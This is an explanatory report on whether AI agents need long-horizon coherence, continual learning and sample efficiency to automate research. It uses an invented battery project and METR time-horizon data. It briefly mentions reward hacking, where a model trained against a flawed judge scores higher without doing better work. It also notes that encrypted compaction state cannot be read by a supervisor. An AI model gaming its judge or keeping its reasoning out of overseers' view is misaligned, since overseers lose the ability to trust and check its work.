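# Long-horizon coherence and continual learning as prerequisites for automated research

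## What do sustained work, learning on the job and learning from few experiments mean for an AI system?

Automated research is scientific work in which an AI system, with little or no human direction, chooses questions, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and decides what to do next. Most current attempts build on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can also write code and operate software. Systems built on them already carry out many separate research tasks, but a whole project requires more, because it can last for months, the people doing it usually improve along the way, and experiments are often too slow or expensive to repeat more than a few times.

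Sustained work requires long-horizon coherence, which means keeping to a goal and acting consistently with earlier findings over a long run of dependent steps. Learning on the job is called continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from experience gained in use without losing earlier abilities. Learning from few experiments depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example, trial or experiment. Some researchers argue that AI cannot take over science until it has all three.

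### One project over four months

An invented project illustrates the differences. A battery chemist wants to know why test cells with a new protective coating lose a fifth of their capacity within 50 charging cycles. Running a batch through those cycles takes about 25 days. Her first hypothesis is that traces of water in the electrolyte, the liquid between the electrodes, attack the coating. On day 1 she assembles three cells with a much drier electrolyte. One of the holders has a worn screw and clamps its cell loosely, which she notes in her lab book and then stops thinking about. By day 26 two of the cells have faded as badly as before, so the water hypothesis was wrong. The loosely clamped cell has faded somewhat less, but she puts that down to chance.

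On day 35 she tries a thicker coating on two cells. Both short-circuit within two days, so she learns nothing about fading. But when she takes them apart, she finds a ring of fine cracks exactly where the holder presses on the coating. From then on she checks every coating under a microscope after clamping it. On day 60, while planning the next batch, she remembers the worn screw and realises that cracks might explain the fading too. She builds seven cells that differ only in pressure, three in tight holders and four in loose ones. By day 90 the tight cells have lost about a fifth of their capacity and the loose ones about a twentieth. She spends the last month ruling out other explanations and writing up.

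Her conclusion rests on twelve cells, two of which never gave a usable measurement. There are 35 ways to pick three cells from the seven in the final batch, so if pressure made no difference, the three tight cells would have a 1 in 35 chance of being the three worst. That is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Much of her confidence comes from the position of the cracks, the odd cell in the first batch, and general knowledge of how brittle layers behave under load.

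Long-horizon coherence keeps the chemist's work consistent over the 120 days. She keeps investigating why the cells fade and resists the temptation to start building a better cell instead. She does not go back to drying the electrolyte on day 70. In the last batch she keeps the original coating thickness, because changing it together with the pressure would spoil the comparison. Each of these choices depends on something she settled weeks earlier, and a single lapse could add another 25 days to the work.

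The chemist shows continual learning when, on her next project, she still inspects coatings and suspects mechanical damage sooner, without getting worse at mixing electrolytes. Her sample efficiency is how much she learned from each cell. A colleague who needed sixty cells to reach the same conclusion would have been less sample-efficient, but could have been just as coherent and remembered the lesson just as well.

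A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others. A laboratory robot that follows a 120-day script applies the same settings on the last day as on the first, but is no better at the work when it starts its next script. A spam filter improves for years if its operator retrains it every night on users' corrections, but each message is a separate decision, so the filter has no long chain of steps to keep consistent. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the game-playing program AlphaZero as a central example of continual learning, because it changes so much over a million games against itself. A research project could not build a million battery cells to learn from in the same way. A language model may pick up an unfamiliar data format from only three examples, but retain nothing of it in the next conversation.

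### How a language-model agent works

The last of these cases arises because a language model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that training sets, normally stay fixed in use. Unless its developer replaces it, the model that answers on day 60 is identical to the one that answered on day 1.

An agent is such a model together with a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory files and a work loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. It passes the prompt to the model as tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model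 returns a tool request, the scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final message.

Codex does not rely on anything the server stored from earlier requests, so each prompt repeats the previous one in full and adds to it. Apart from what is in its weights, the model therefore has access to its project only through the prompt and whatever its tools can fetch. The prompt's length is limited by the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window.

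A model can still adapt within its context window. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as a model's ability to pick up new patterns from examples in the prompt without updating its weights, even when those patterns did not occur in training. An agent with the records of nine battery cells in its prompt may predict the tenth quite well. Once the records are removed, the same model predicts no better than it did before seeing them.

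When the context window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long working history with a summary. Anthropic's documentation page *Compaction* describes the process for its Claude models. Once the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model summarizes the conversation so far. The system then drops all messages before the summary and continues from there. The default instruction is to write down anything that would help the model continue, including the state of the work, the next steps and the lessons learned. Developers can replace that instruction, for example with one that prioritizes technical decisions.

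OpenAI offers a form of compaction that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens, as an encrypted item that is not meant to be readable by people. A supervisor could check a plain-text summary for the worn screw, but not this item. Anthropic also describes a milder step, which deletes old tool outputs that the agent can fetch again but keeps a record of the calls.

None of this changes the model's weights, which change during training. For agents, an important part of training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier (any procedure that judges whether a piece of work is correct or good) scores each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In symbols, the aim is to find weights θ that maximise E[R(τ)], the average score R over attempts τ that the model generates with those weights.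 *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that running code or checking a mathematical answer can supply such scores automatically, whereas many real tasks, including long-horizon planning, have no clear signal. Developers normally do this training before they release a model, so if a deployed agent has two cells short-circuit on day 35, the failure doesn't lead to a weight update unless someone arranges one.

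### Where a fact from day 1 can be on day 60

An AI agent in the chemist's place could take the worn screw into account when planning the third batch only if a record of it were in the context window, in a file or in the weights. According to Hou and colleagues, weights take the most effort to change but give the most reliable recall. The context window takes the least effort to write to but is the easiest to lose, and external memory such as a file lies in between.

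The note stays in the context window word for word, but only while the session runs and the window has room. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of its programming agent Claude Code begins with a fresh context window. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can no longer form lasting new memories.

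Compaction is a subtler danger. On day 20 nothing yet connects a loose screw with the fading, so a competent summary would leave it out. A summary may also keep a decision but omit the reason for it. Hou and colleagues warn that an agent can then undo a hard-won improvement without any sign of a problem. In the battery project, an agent that no longer had the reason for the original coating thickness might change it halfway through the comparison. Even a note that is still in the context window may have no effect, because how well models use a fact in a long context depends on where it appears.

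Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, read, update and delete files that remain available in later conversations. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* describes a related arrangement for long programming projects, in which one agent sets up the working environment and another makes a little progress in each session and leaves material for the next. But a note helps only if the agent writes it and then opens it on day 60, when it is needed. A search for "cracks" will not necessarily turn up a line about a screw, and the agent may have deleted that line or buried it under hundreds of outdated entries. Files also preserve mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded on day 10 that water causes the fading, later sessions may start from that claim. Hou and colleagues describe how an error in memory can reinforce itself in this way.

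The note reaches the model's weights only if someone trains the model on the project's records, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. If that training works, the model can use the records without needing space in its context window or a successful search. Later training can still damage what the model learned earlier, and severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting.

A worn screw is also an easy case because one sentence can describe it. The chemist became quicker to suspect mechanical damage, which is harder to write down. A file can contain a rule to inspect coatings after clamping, but much of the disagreement about continual learning is over whether any number of such rules can reproduce her improved judgment.

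### What counts as continual learning

The older research literature defined continual learning narrowly. A model trains on a series of tasks, and after task k it should have a low total error on all the tasks so far, L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k, where L_i is its expected error on task i, even though most of the data from earlier tasks is no longer available. Hou and colleagues observe that this setting assumes that learning happens in a training stage before release, that its results end up in the weights, and that gradient-based training puts them there.

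Deployed agents may not fit any of these assumptions, so a broader working definition is more useful. An effective continual learner keeps receiving persistent updates while in use, gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before. The updates can be to its weights, context, memory files, scaffold or tools, but they must persist. Sampling fifty answers and picking the best improves the reply to one question, but as Hou and colleagues note about methods of this sort, the system is usually unchanged afterwards.

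How long an update must last depends on its purpose. A context that stayed intact for all 120 days would serve the battery project even if the operator erased it on day 121. Erasing it would only undo an update, whereas catastrophic forgetting destroys an ability the system already had. The definition also makes continual learning a matter of degree. Because the definition requires efficient gains, continual learning partly overlaps with sample efficiency, but an agent could draw the right conclusion from twelve cells and still carry nothing over into its next project.

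Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning counts as continual learning. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it can in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*. Byrnes distinguishes information, which keeps a system up to date with what is going on, from knowledge, which gives it new ways of thinking about the world, and he counts only learning that adds knowledge as real continual learning. Such learning, he says, can build on itself almost without limit and arrive at things that nobody in the environment has demonstrated. He argues that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert.

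One commenter on Byrnes's essay described an agent that records new facts in a database and looks them up later. The agent might in time store the usable content of a thousand unwritten textbooks, and the commenter saw no good reason to deny that it was learning. Byrnes answered that this was definitely not what he meant by "real" continual learning, and that he had no opinion on whether to use the term for it. Another commenter suspected that the disagreement was really about whether language models understand anything deeply, with or without updates.

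Hou and colleagues take a middle position. They think rule files and growing tool collections already provide part of continual learning, but a person usually revises them, so the system is not improving from its own experience. They allow exceptions such as Voyager, an agent that writes reusable skills as code and stores them in a library. They also report the opposing view that, with enough context and computing power, a combination of models, memory and search would behave just like a system that learns continually.

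Part of this disagreement is about what counts as learning, and the broad definition settles that part by counting in-context learning for as long as its effects last. The substantive question is whether a model with fixed weights can build new concepts on other new concepts that exist only in its notes. The battery project hardly tests this, because its lesson about clamping uses ideas found in any chemistry textbook. A project in which the model had to invent its own concepts would be a demanding test.

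Can AI systems keep up research for months, learn from it and draw sound conclusions, either directly or through substitutes such as written memory, further training and automated search? If a system could do this, would the same abilities let it do almost everything else that people do?

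## Why might research be impossible to automate without learning on the job?

After four months and one wrong hypothesis, the battery chemist was quicker to suspect mechanical damage. Some people argue that a system which cannot improve in this way will never take over research. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competence in research comes largely from accumulated practice.
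2. Current AI models do not accumulate practice while they are in use.
3. Instructions and summaries cannot carry what practice teaches.
4. So a model stays at the level of a gifted newcomer, however long it works.

Even if all of this is right, it shows that AI cannot take over research only if gifted newcomers could not do the work by themselves, however many there were.

### Patel's case

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a widely read version of this argument in June 2025. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* explains why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, later than some of his guests did. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language model tools to rewrite automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him draft essays. He rated the results five out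 of ten, even though short tasks with text as input and output should suit a language model. The bigger problem was that the tools didn't improve with use. He could adjust their instructions, but he couldn't give them the kind of general feedback that makes an employee better at a job, so he kept hiring people.

Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise, rather than because of their raw intelligence. His editors became very good because they noticed many little things about what his audience responds to and what excites him.

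Patel compares this to learning the saxophone. A child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. Suppose a teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and has to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Patel thinks that no notes would ever be good enough, and that users have no other way to teach a language model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he went further and claimed that even an endless line of students, each adding to the notes, would never produce a text that let the next one play well at the first attempt.

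Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it his version, it can make good ones. The model loses that grasp of his style when the session ends. Even when Claude Code compacted a session into a summary, it often reversed an optimization that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

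He was writing about office work in general, and he did not think the obstacle was permanent. He expected that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. But he thought there was a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

### How much of research is learned by practice

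Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead (excerpt reposted by Kellogg, 2025, in *Bluesky Thread*). He described a superintelligent 15-year-old who would know very little but would be an eager student.

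Developers could instead give a model its practice before release, through reinforcement learning on many research-like tasks. Sutskever doubts that such practice carries over well. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

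Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful about training in advance. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that the early language model GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, did not generalize well, but its successor GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did. He expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics competitions to many other tasks. The precedent is encouraging, but it concerns text prediction, where signals of success come far more often and sooner than they do in months of research.

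Another reply is that models mostly fail for other reasons. In a comment below Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and he found it plausible that its absence limited the podcasting tools. But he thought most useful tasks were limited by something else. In software engineering, agents at the time could not match people who had three hours for a task, usually because the agents were confused or bad at acting independently. That was a fair description of mid-2025, but it does not refute the premise, because lack of practice could become the next limit once agents stop getting confused.

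Amodei's experience suggests that the inability to learn on the job has not been a major obstacle in programming. He told Patel that by February 2026 some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, and that unfamiliarity with the company's codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. However, he is describing his own company's product, and programming may be an unusually favourable case.

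Patel's evidence comes largely from editing, which only partly overlaps with research. An editor works to the taste of one person and one audience, and nobody has fully written that taste down. Some of the chemist's knowledge is similar. She knows which cell holder clamps loosely, how her lab labels its data, which experiments her colleagues tried and never published, and how much evidence her supervisor wants before moving on. Even a brilliant visitor would need weeks to pick this up.

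But much of what she needs is public. Textbooks cover electrochemistry, the behaviour of brittle layers under load and the calculation that gave her odds of 1 in 35. A model has this knowledge from the start, and usually more of it than any one person. The standard of success is also less personal than in editing, because a cell keeps or loses its capacity no matter who runs the lab. She developed her sense of which questions deserve a month of work through earlier projects, much as an editor develops a feel for an audience through earlier videos, but published papers contain traces of it, so a model might learn part of it in training.

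The analogy with an employee is therefore strongest for laboratory work with ageing equipment and unwritten routines, and weakest for mathematics and research done entirely on computers, where most of what a newcomer has to learn already exists as text or code.

Practice probably makes human researchers better, but the argument holds only if a machine could not become competent another way. One could test this by giving the same projects to new graduates, veterans, and a model with fixed weights and no notes from earlier projects, then having judges rate the results without knowing who produced them. If the veterans clearly beat the graduates and the model matched the veterans, machines would not need the on-the-job practice that helps people.

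### Whether the lack of learning in use is a deep problem

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that released models do not learn from use as people do. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He mentioned this alongside other deficits, including too little intelligence and trouble operating computers, and thought it would take about a decade to fix them all. He called the problems tractable and the decade an intuition from some 15 years in the field. In May 2026, Andrew Lampinen wrote in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that he saw a growing sense that continual learning was among the largest gaps between people and AI.

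Patel considers reinforcement learning a poor substitute for learning on the job because it is not a deliberate, adaptive process. He argues that his editors would never have become so good if he had needed to build a separate training environment for every part of their job. Greenblatt replied that the two kinds of learning are not so different. His best guess is that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's comment or from looking at the result, and then adjust. A developer could train a model on both of these types of feedback.

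Greenblatt thinks this currently works worse for AI because AI is worse at self-verification, or judging whether its own work is good, and at sample efficiency, or learning from little data. The judgment has to hold up under training, because a model trained against a flawed judge will learn to produce work that scores higher without being better. He considers both differences a matter of degree and says AI is improving at both. When a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he conceded that there was no great public evidence of recent gains in the algorithms, and inferred progress from the companies' strong incentive to make it.

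Greenblatt expected that some fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's own tasks. He guessed that companies had not turned this into an easy product because they had simpler improvements to make first.

But a difference of degree can rule out some kinds of research. The chemist needed three batches of cells. A learner that needed a hundred, each taking 25 days and depending on the one before, would finish after almost seven years. If each experiment ran on a computer in minutes, the same inefficiency might only cost money.

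Amodei expects continual learning to be solved soon. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he said there was maybe some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". He compared it to reasoning, which he said had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but turned out to need only reinforcement learning and room for the model to write down its thoughts. Patel had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from reasoning when he discussed how soon AI would operate computers well. He wrote that even the seemingly simple idea behind reasoning models took two years after the launch of GPT-4 to result in a released model.

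Amodei did not describe his evidence, so outsiders cannot weigh it. In February 2026 he told Patel there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In August, however, Patel still described it as yet to come. Forecasts also depend on whether automated AI researchers would solve the problem themselves.

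Researchers could test whether models still fail to learn on the job by giving the same new project and instructions to a model that has worked in a laboratory for six months and to a fresh copy of it. If the experienced model does clearly better, and nobody has retrained it by hand or edited its notes, it has learned from its work. Giving its notes to the fresh copy would then show how much of the advantage came from the notes.

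### What text can carry

Patel's examples give uneven support to the claim that what someone learns through practice cannot be put into text. The lost optimization is the weakest example. By his own account, the summary left out the explanation, so the summary could have included it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment, where the model would see it before changing anything, though he said he did not know whether this worked yet.

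The essay-writing example even counts somewhat against Patel's argument. A few paragraphs in his own style were enough to improve the model's suggestions, although he would have struggled to describe that style. Mowshowitz proposed collecting such examples and loading them at the start of every session, and a few finished pieces may help even where an abstract description fails.

Playing the saxophone is a harder case because it requires control of breath and fingers that nobody learns from reading. But much of an AI researcher's work is writing text and code, so its notes can contain the work itself as well as advice about it. Mowshowitz listed other advantages that the students in the analogy lack. A model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens or more at once, look up far more than that, build tools, and try again from exactly the same starting point as often as its user likes. He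 was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. Similarly, the chemist could turn her lesson about clamping into an automatic inspection that every later agent runs. Somebody would still have to discover the lesson first, and she could not automate a hunch she was unable to specify.

Amodei told Patel that a new engineer may need six months to learn a large codebase, whereas a model reads it into its context window. Patel objected that the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that, at least in this case, the context contained everything a person would have learned on the job. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that whether a model needs to learn on the job depends on how much of the work is recorded. A laboratory that logs every reading, failed run and equipment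 fault gives a model much more to work with than one where people share such things only in conversation.

Patel also brought up a trial in which experienced developers worked on code they knew well. They felt faster with AI but got about 20 percent less done. The reason may be that the models lacked the developers' familiarity with the code, although slow tools or mistakes could have had the same effect. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier.

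In some respects the context window is a better store than the weights. Patel worked out an example for Karpathy using Llama 3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights can hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. When the model reads text in its context window, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what is in the context window to working memory. But these figures only measure storage, and a chemist who could recite every reading from sixty cells might still not suspect the holder.

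Amodei estimated that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He had earlier said on Big Technology Podcast that nothing in machine learning prevented a context of 100 million words, about as many as a person hears in a lifetime, and that the difficulty was in running such a model. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown little in the previous two years or so and that people reported worse performance with very long contexts.

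Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further than Amodei. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the current path of AI progress. He says larger and better systems will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free", as quoted in Transformer. He thinks researchers will eventually solve continual learning proper, but that this will produce a new type of AI. One reader of Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, remarked that Patel meant long-term changes to the weights, while Lambert's "memory" was closer to in-context learning. If so, Patel and Lambert could agree about the mechanism and still disagree about how well it will perform.

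Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, likewise thought that a lack of context and trouble with particular tasks held agents back more than a lack of intelligence, especially outside programming. He thought people could solve much of this quickly if they put in the work. Both men are making predictions, which experiments with written memory can test for one kind of work at a time.

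In its strongest form, Patel's claim is that no text would be enough for a model to learn some skills. A single set of notes that brought a fresh model up to the level of an experienced one would refute the claim for that skill. Confirming it is harder, because even if many sets of notes failed, better ones might exist.

### Whether newcomers would be enough

Suppose the argument so far is right and models remain like gifted newcomers who never learn on the job. On Big Technology Podcast, Amodei asked his host to imagine a Nobel laureate in biology who can no longer absorb any new information. He said that one such person would be at a serious disadvantage, but ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

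A laureate has already had decades of practice, so Amodei's example assumes that training before release can supply what Patel thinks only the job can teach. If the ten million laureates absorbed nothing new, none of them could build on another's discovery, and the breakthroughs would eventually run out. Actual models are less restricted, because they can read each other's results. Amodei said that learning within the context window fills many of the gaps but not all of them.

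Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in his reply to Patel, without referring to the laureates. He said AI would probably automate AI research fully before it matched the best humans at learning efficiently on the job. Developers could make up for slow learning with many artificial training environments, a lot of computing power and far more data than any person sees, and they only have to train a model once to run many copies of it.

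He also gave a reason to think that research requires less than human-level learning. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, over 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as much per operation as the best humans would end such a run far more capable than any of them. His forecast is about AI research, though, where many experiments are programs that finish quickly. It applies less well to battery research, because extra computing power does not make a cell age faster.

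Some of the other replies are about economic value. Amodei told Patel that AI could earn trillions of dollars without continual learning, and Mowshowitz wrote that models stuck at roughly their mid-2025 level would still transform the economy. Both could be right even if people still chose the research questions and carried lessons from one project to the next. A test of whether fixed models are enough would have to give a group of them a series of projects, each dependent on the previous one's findings, and keep people from passing on the lessons. If the findings kept building on one another for years, research would not need learning on the job.

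## How fast does an agent's reliability fall as its task gets longer?

Agents can build on one another's findings only if each of them finishes what it starts. They finish most short tasks but fail at many long ones. The best-known measurements of this decline come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced them, suggests that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step.

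### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures this. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. An AI agent makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks.

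The last step is to fit a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The fitted probability of success is P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freshly hired contractor, and someone who knew the project would need less time. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that someone can understand only if they know what has already been tried.

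Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them, and because the model was close to solving the whole suite. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

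METR has since expanded its task suite and published the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about one work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. The new suite also contains tasks that require more judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

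Individual horizons are uncertain even when the suite has enough long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times. If those times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, all horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

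A more basic limitation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws on METR's list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few punish a single mistake. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents succeeded only 46% of the time on the company's own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours. Witkin's conclusion is still too strong, because results on tidy tasks can show how fast agents are improving and give a rough upper limit on how well they do in messier conditions.

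### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results. Suppose that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. To get through two hours it must get through one hour twice, so the probabilities multiply, and success declines like a radioactive substance with half-life h:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

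An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then complete 25% of 32-hour tasks and about 18% of 40-hour tasks. The formula also gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, which is a little over five hours for this agent. Its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes.

Measurements do not fit Ord's formula well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, where the formula predicts 93 minutes. The model failed a fifth of tasks that took people about half an hour, but still completed half of those that took nearly five hours.

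Most of the mismatch probably arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An invented example shows how such a mixture changes the curve's shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on familiar tasks and 30 minutes on unfamiliar ones, that each kind makes up half of all tasks, and that Ord's model is exactly right for each kind. Across all tasks, the agent's 80% horizon is then 22 minutes and its 50% horizon is 2 hours and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.15 instead of the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts. The 80% horizon is short because the agent soon fails many of the unfamiliar tasks,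 and the 50% horizon is much longer because the agent still succeeds at most of the familiar ones.

Claude Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon of 27 minutes may also be fragile. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a slight difference in ability can change a horizon in that range substantially.

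The choice of curve matters even more for long tasks. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours had a curve as shallow as that of Claude Opus 4.5, it would complete 37% of 40-hour tasks, about twice as many as under a constant failure rate. But its 80% horizon would be only about an hour and a half. Both percentages are averages over many tasks, so a laboratory can't use them to determine whether its own project is of the familiar kind.

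### How much checking helps

So far the agent has had one attempt, with no checks until the end. Suppose instead that it does the 40-hour task in five 8-hour stages, and a verifier checks each stage before the next one starts. With a constant failure rate and a 16-hour horizon, the agent gets a stage right with probability 2^(−0.5), or about 71%. If the verifier rejects the result, the agent tries that stage again, up to three attempts in total.

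With a perfect verifier, a stage fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens 2.5% of the time. The chance that all five stages succeed is then 0.975⁵, or about 88%. The agent would do about 55 hours' worth of human work on average, because it repeats some stages.

Now suppose the verifier accepts all good work but also half of all bad work. Each attempt is good with probability 0.707, bad but accepted with probability 0.146, and rejected with probability 0.146. The chance that a stage ends with good work is 0.707 × (1 + 0.146 + 0.146²), or about 83%, and the chance that all five stages do is about 38%.

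| How the agent does the 40-hour task | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 18% |
| Up to three attempts at the whole task, perfect check at the end | 44% |
| Five stages, up to three attempts each, verifier misses half of bad stages | 38% |
| Five stages, up to three attempts each, verifier misses about 6% of bad stages | 80% |
| Five stages, up to three attempts each, perfect verifier | 88% |

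The flawed verifier does more than twice as well as no checking, but it makes failures harder to see. The agent completes all five stages 98% of the time, and about three in five of those finished projects contain an error the verifier missed. A laboratory would need another way to identify them. Longer horizons help because better agents make fewer errors for the verifier to catch. With a horizon of 40 hours, the same flawed verifier would give a correct result about 70% of the time.

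These calculations also assume that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but METR's results for GPT-5 cast doubt on that. If an agent fails at a stage because it can't do it, two more attempts will fail too. In the worst case, where all failures are of this kind, the chance of success would stay at 18% even with a perfect verifier, though the verifier would still detect that the project had failed.

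Some research comes close to the favourable case. A mathematician can break a proof into lemmas and have a program check each one. An engineer speeding up a program can run its tests and time it after every change. In both cases, the check takes minutes and catches nearly all the errors it is meant to catch, though checking a lemma does not show whether it will be useful in the final proof.

The battery project from the beginning of this report is harder to divide neatly. An inspector could have checked on the same day whether a cell was assembled according to plan, and might have caught the loose screw. But testing the water hypothesis required running the cells for 25 days, so three attempts would have taken two and a half months. The chemist also could not have listed her stages on day 1, because she thought of the pressure experiment only after seeing the cracks. The step most likely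 to go wrong was deciding what the results meant, and she could check that only with her own judgment and her colleagues'.

### What goes wrong during a long run

METR's data show how often agents fail at long tasks, but not why. Experiments with artificial tasks can help identify the causes, because the experimenter can change the number of steps and leave everything else the same.

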